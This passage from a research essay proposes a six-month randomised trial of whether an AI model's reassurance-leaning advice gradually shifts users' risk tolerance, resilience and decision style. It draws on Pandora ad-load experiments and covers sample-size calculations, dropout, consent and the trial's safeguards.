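Drawing new people every day also has a statistical disadvantage. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) points out that if the same people stay in a group, researchers can use their earlier behaviour to make the comparison more precise. In its worked example, for experiments of up to 11 days, a fixed group with a week of earlier data gives a more precise estimate than a new daily sample of the same size. For a study of dispositions, where each measurement takes a participant half an hour, fixed groups are the only practical choice.

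An assistant's memory complicates the design in a way the search page did not. After six months, a comfort-leaning assistant may have stored notes about Ruth that a neutral one would not. If both groups of users then switch to the same model but keep their notes, the model will still treat them differently. Researchers would have to clear or standardise the notes before attributing any remaining difference to the users.

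### Twenty-one months of radio ads

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, nine randomly chosen groups heard different numbers of ads. Each group had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with either one ad per break, two ads per break, or one and two alternately. A tenth group, of 18 million people, kept the usual ad schedule. Everyone stayed in the same group throughout.

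The groups differed less than planned, because Pandora sometimes had no suitable ad to play and the experiment covered only its mobile app. The group with the most ads heard about 5.0 an hour and the group with the fewest about 2.7. Goli and colleagues therefore measured exposure by each group's average. They did not use individual figures, because advertisers pay more to reach some people than others. City dwellers, for instance, might hear more ads and also listen less for unrelated reasons.

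In the last month of the experiment, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect built up slowly. A 1% increase in ads cut listening by about 0.02% at the beginning and 0.07% at the end, and the gap between the groups kept widening for 12 to 15 months. A trial lasting a month or two would have underestimated the final effect by a factor of about three.

The researchers also analysed the same data as if there had been no experiment, using several methods common in survey research, including panel methods. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. For example, they suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them. Surveys of chatbot users rely on similar methods and have far less data.

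Pandora's result shows that an effect can keep growing for a year, but not that listeners became steadily more irritated by ads. About 40% of the fall in listening came from people who did not use Pandora at all in the final month. If a few people stopped listening each week and seldom came back, the total loss of listening would grow even if each ad annoyed listeners no more in the second year than in the first. That is closer to Ruth not applying for the job than to a change in her character. The experiment also never returned everyone to the same number of ads, so it cannot show how much of the effect would have remained afterwards.

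The right length for a study depends on the outcome being measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes an experiment on more than seven million Pandora users over 18 months. The effect of ad load on listening took more than a year to settle, but the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

### Showing that an effect builds up

A difference between groups after six months is not enough to show that an effect accumulated, because the whole difference might have appeared in the first week. The table gives three hypothetical patterns that look identical after four weeks. Each figure is the gap, in SD, between people with a comfort-leaning assistant and people with an even-handed one. The last column shows the gap after everyone has spent 12 weeks with the even-handed assistant.

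| How the influence behaves | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 12 weeks after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present only while the assistant leans | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Builds up, but 20% fades each week | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Builds up, and 2% fades each week | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Researchers need to measure participants several times to see whether the gap between groups grows, and then give everyone the same assistant for a period to see how much of the gap remains. They also need to vary the length of exposure. Suppose one group uses the comfort-leaning assistant for six months and another uses it for only the last four weeks. Both groups have the same assistant on the day of the test, so neither the season nor the tone of that morning's reply can explain a difference between them.

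The test itself has to offer people fresh choices, which their earlier decisions have not affected.

### How many people it would take

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference between the groups in SD. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For d = 0.1, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th, n is about 1,570.

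That assumes perfect measurement. Random error spreads people's scores out without moving the groups further apart, so the difference looks smaller relative to the spread. To compensate, one divides the planned sample size by the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, the trial needs about 3,140 people per group.

Testing everyone at the start as well as the end reduces the number of participants needed, because the first score accounts for part of the variation in the second. If the two scores have a correlation r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With r at 0.5, about 2,350 people are enough. But if half the participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 4,700.

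The next table repeats the calculation for the average reliability of lotteries and similar tasks (0.25) and of self-descriptions of risk preference (0.61).

| People per group to detect d = 0.1 | Behavioural task | Reliability of 0.5 | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| With perfect measurement | 1,570 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| Allowing for measurement error | 6,280 | 3,140 | 2,570 |
| After adjusting for the first test | 5,890 | 2,350 | 1,620 |
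| To recruit, if half drop out | 11,800 | 4,700 | 3,230 |

These figures are slightly optimistic because the table assumes that the correlation between two scores on the same measure equals the measure's reliability. The correlation normally can't be higher than that, and it is lower if people's true positions change relative to one another.

A cheap remedy is to repeat the task. Averaging k similar tests raises a reliability of R to

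k · R / (1 + (k − 1) · R)

so four lottery sessions with a reliability of 0.25 each give an average with a reliability of about 0.57. Four sessions of five minutes would save the researchers from recruiting thousands more people. The sessions should fall on different days.

Few existing trials come near these numbers. The French trial is an exception, since Fréget and colleagues planned for 4,000 people to finish in each group. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 0.3, but the effect on loneliness turned out to be about 0.10. They gained precision by surveying people repeatedly, but when a trial is small relative to the effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large.

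### A six-month trial

The proposed trial uses one model, kept unchanged throughout. When a participant asks about a personal decision, the model drafts several replies, and a separate check removes any that a reasonable adviser would not give. The even-handed version sends one of the remaining replies at random. The comfort version sends the one that most favours reassurance, the familiar option or less effort. All participants get acceptable replies, and only the way they are selected differs. A pilot study would confirm that the selected replies are similar in length, accuracy and warmth.

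| Group | Weeks 1–22 | Weeks 23–26 | Weeks 27–38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long exposure | Comfort | Comfort | Even-handed |
| Short exposure | Even-handed | Comfort | Even-handed |
| Comparison | Even-handed | Even-handed | Even-handed |

Participants are adults who already ask an assistant for personal advice at least once a week. They all use the even-handed version for four weeks before random assignment, so that people who would drop out early can leave without unbalancing the groups. Once a week, the assistant asks whether they are facing a decision or a difficulty, so anyone who answers every time has at least 26 relevant conversations. If none of the influence faded, each conversation would have to shift a long-exposure user by about 0.004 SD to produce a total shift of 0.1 SD.

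The trial has one primary outcome for each disposition:

- **Risk tolerance:** the sure amount a person accepts instead of a lottery with known odds, averaged over four days. Real payments follow from a random selection of choices.
- **Resilience:** symptoms of anxiety and depression compared with what is typical for someone under the same amount of stress.
- **Decision style:** the five statements about avoidance from Scott and Bruce's questionnaire.

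Participants complete all three before assignment and in weeks 4, 12, 22, 26 and 38. Secondary questions help explain any change. For instance, participants estimate how often new jobs go wrong, so that researchers don't mistake a rise in pessimism for a fall in risk tolerance. By week 22 the short-exposure and comparison groups have had identical treatment, so a clear difference between them would point to a fault in the trial.

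The study should check questionnaire answers against real behaviour. In week 30, when everyone has had the even-handed assistant for a month, each participant is invited to apply for a £1,000 training grant and to join a free course. The grant application takes 45 minutes, and one applicant in 20 succeeds. Most people fail the first exercise of the course. The researchers record how many people send the application and how many abandon the course after failing the exercise. If 30% of the comparison group applied for the grant, an effect of 0.1 SD would mean that about 25% of the long-exposure group applied.

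At the start, participants also list three things they intend to do within six months, such as changing jobs or raising a problem with a friend. The number they have done by week 26 measures how much the assistant's lean helped or hindered them, whether or not it changed their risk tolerance, resilience or decision style.

With three primary outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% if the outcomes are independent. Dividing the 5% threshold by three fixes this but raises the number of finishers needed per group by about a third, from 2,350 to about 3,140. Fréget and colleagues planned a less conservative correction, the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the tendency of related outcomes to move together. A cautious plan would still recruit 6,300 people per group, or 18,900 in all. If each spent five hours on the tests at £12 an hour, the rate Kirk and colleagues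 paid, participant payments would come to at most about £1.1 million, not counting the lotteries, the grants and the computing.

An independent board reviews the data in weeks 12 and 22. It ends the comfort condition early if anxiety or depression is worse in the long-exposure group by at least 0.2 SD, with p < 0.001. It halts the trial if the check on replies starts to let harmful ones through. The board does not stop the trial if no effect has appeared by week 12, since a slow effect might not be visible by then. It also does not stop early for a positive result, because the main question is what effect remains in week 38.

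### What could spoil the result

Uneven dropout is the most serious threat. If 60% of the long-exposure group finish but only 50% of the comparison group do, the extra finishers may be unusually cautious or unusually bold, and nobody can tell which. One method, which Fréget and colleagues planned to use, removes the surplus from the group with more finishers twice, first by dropping its highest scores and then by dropping its lowest instead. The two results give the range of possible answers.

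| Finished: long exposure | Finished: comparison | How far the estimate could move either way |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.30 SD |
| 52% | 50% | 0.09 SD |
| 51% | 50% | 0.05 SD |

A difference in dropout of two percentage points between groups would almost be enough to hide or imitate an effect of 0.1 SD. Paying all groups the same should help, since the large difference in bonuses probably contributed to the uneven dropout in the AI deactivation trial. Researchers should also keep testing people who stop using the assistant, because they can still take part in the trial. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that dropout can be similar across groups, at least over a month.

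Participants will also use other assistants. If a third of their personal questions go elsewhere, the difference in exposure between the groups shrinks to two-thirds of what was planned, and the trial needs 2.25 times as many people to detect the same underlying influence. Asking permission to count, but not read, their conversations elsewhere is better than blocking every other assistant for nine months, which would drive people away. It is also better to compare the groups as assigned, because people who used other assistants may differ from the rest, and dropping them would undo the random assignment.

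Freezing the model avoids mid-trial updates, but the model may come to seem outdated, and participants may switch to newer ones. If researchers have to replace it, they should do so for all three groups on the same day and repeat the pilot checks. A new model could still change how strong the lean is. The week 38 comparison would be least affected, because everyone would then have the same version.

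Consent is difficult because telling people exactly what the trial is about could change how they respond, but running it in secret would be worse. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* describes the criticism of platform experiments after Facebook altered users' feeds to see whether this would affect their moods. Participants would learn beforehand that versions of the assistant differ in the kind of advice they tend to give, that this might influence their decisions, and that they can leave at any time and keep the pay they have earned. They would learn which version they had at the end.

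If someone mentions abuse, self-harm, gambling or an urgent health problem, both versions of the assistant should always give the best available reply. The study should also include a button that ends the conversation and alerts the researchers, as Kirk and colleagues' trial did. Participants in that trial used it only to report technical problems, but advice about jobs and relationships could have more serious consequences than the conversations they had.

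### The result that would count against the hypothesis

The researchers should publish their interpretation of each possible result before collecting any data. The table shows the main patterns of results. A "gap" is a difference in the predicted direction that is clearly larger than chance would produce.

| Long exposure against comparison, week 26 | Long against short exposure, week 26 | Long exposure against comparison, week 38 | Interpretation |
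|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | Gap | The influence builds up and lasts |
| Gap | Gap | No gap | It builds up but fades within 12 weeks |
| Gap | No gap | No gap | It acts within weeks and does not build up noticeably |
| No gap | No gap | No gap | No sign that this lean changes people in six months |

Finding no gap is evidence against the hypothesis only if the estimate is precise. With 3,140 finishers per group, each estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.06 SD. The steering argument would fail this test if, for all three dispositions, the estimates in weeks 26 and 38 ruled out an effect of 0.1 SD or more in the predicted direction, after allowing for the margin of error. If the true effect is zero, each estimate has about a 90% chance of ruling out an effect that large, so the trial could easily leave one disposition unresolved.

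The failure would also have to come after real exposure. If people in the long-exposure group ignored the comfort version's advice, the trial would refute the second premise (that users act on the lean) without testing the later ones. The list of intentions helps show whether the advice affected behavior. If the long-exposure group carried out fewer of their plans but responded to the lotteries and the grant like everyone else, the assistant would have affected what they did without changing their dispositions.

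A clear null result would apply only to one kind of lean, in one model, over six months. If risk tolerance changed as slowly as listening did on Pandora, a six-month trial would miss part of the effect. Only a provider could realistically continue the comparison for several years, so independent researchers would need its cooperation.

The two commercial precedents show what that cooperation can involve. Pandora let Goli and colleagues publish their scientific results on the understanding that they would not discuss the policy implications for the company. To protect confidential figures, they reported listening only relative to the control group. Five of the Facebook study's seven authors worked for Meta during the research. An agreement on assistants should let outside researchers choose the outcomes, run the analysis on the company's records and publish whatever they find. The provider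 could protect users' privacy by supplying counts and group assignments without the conversations, and only for users who had agreed to take part.
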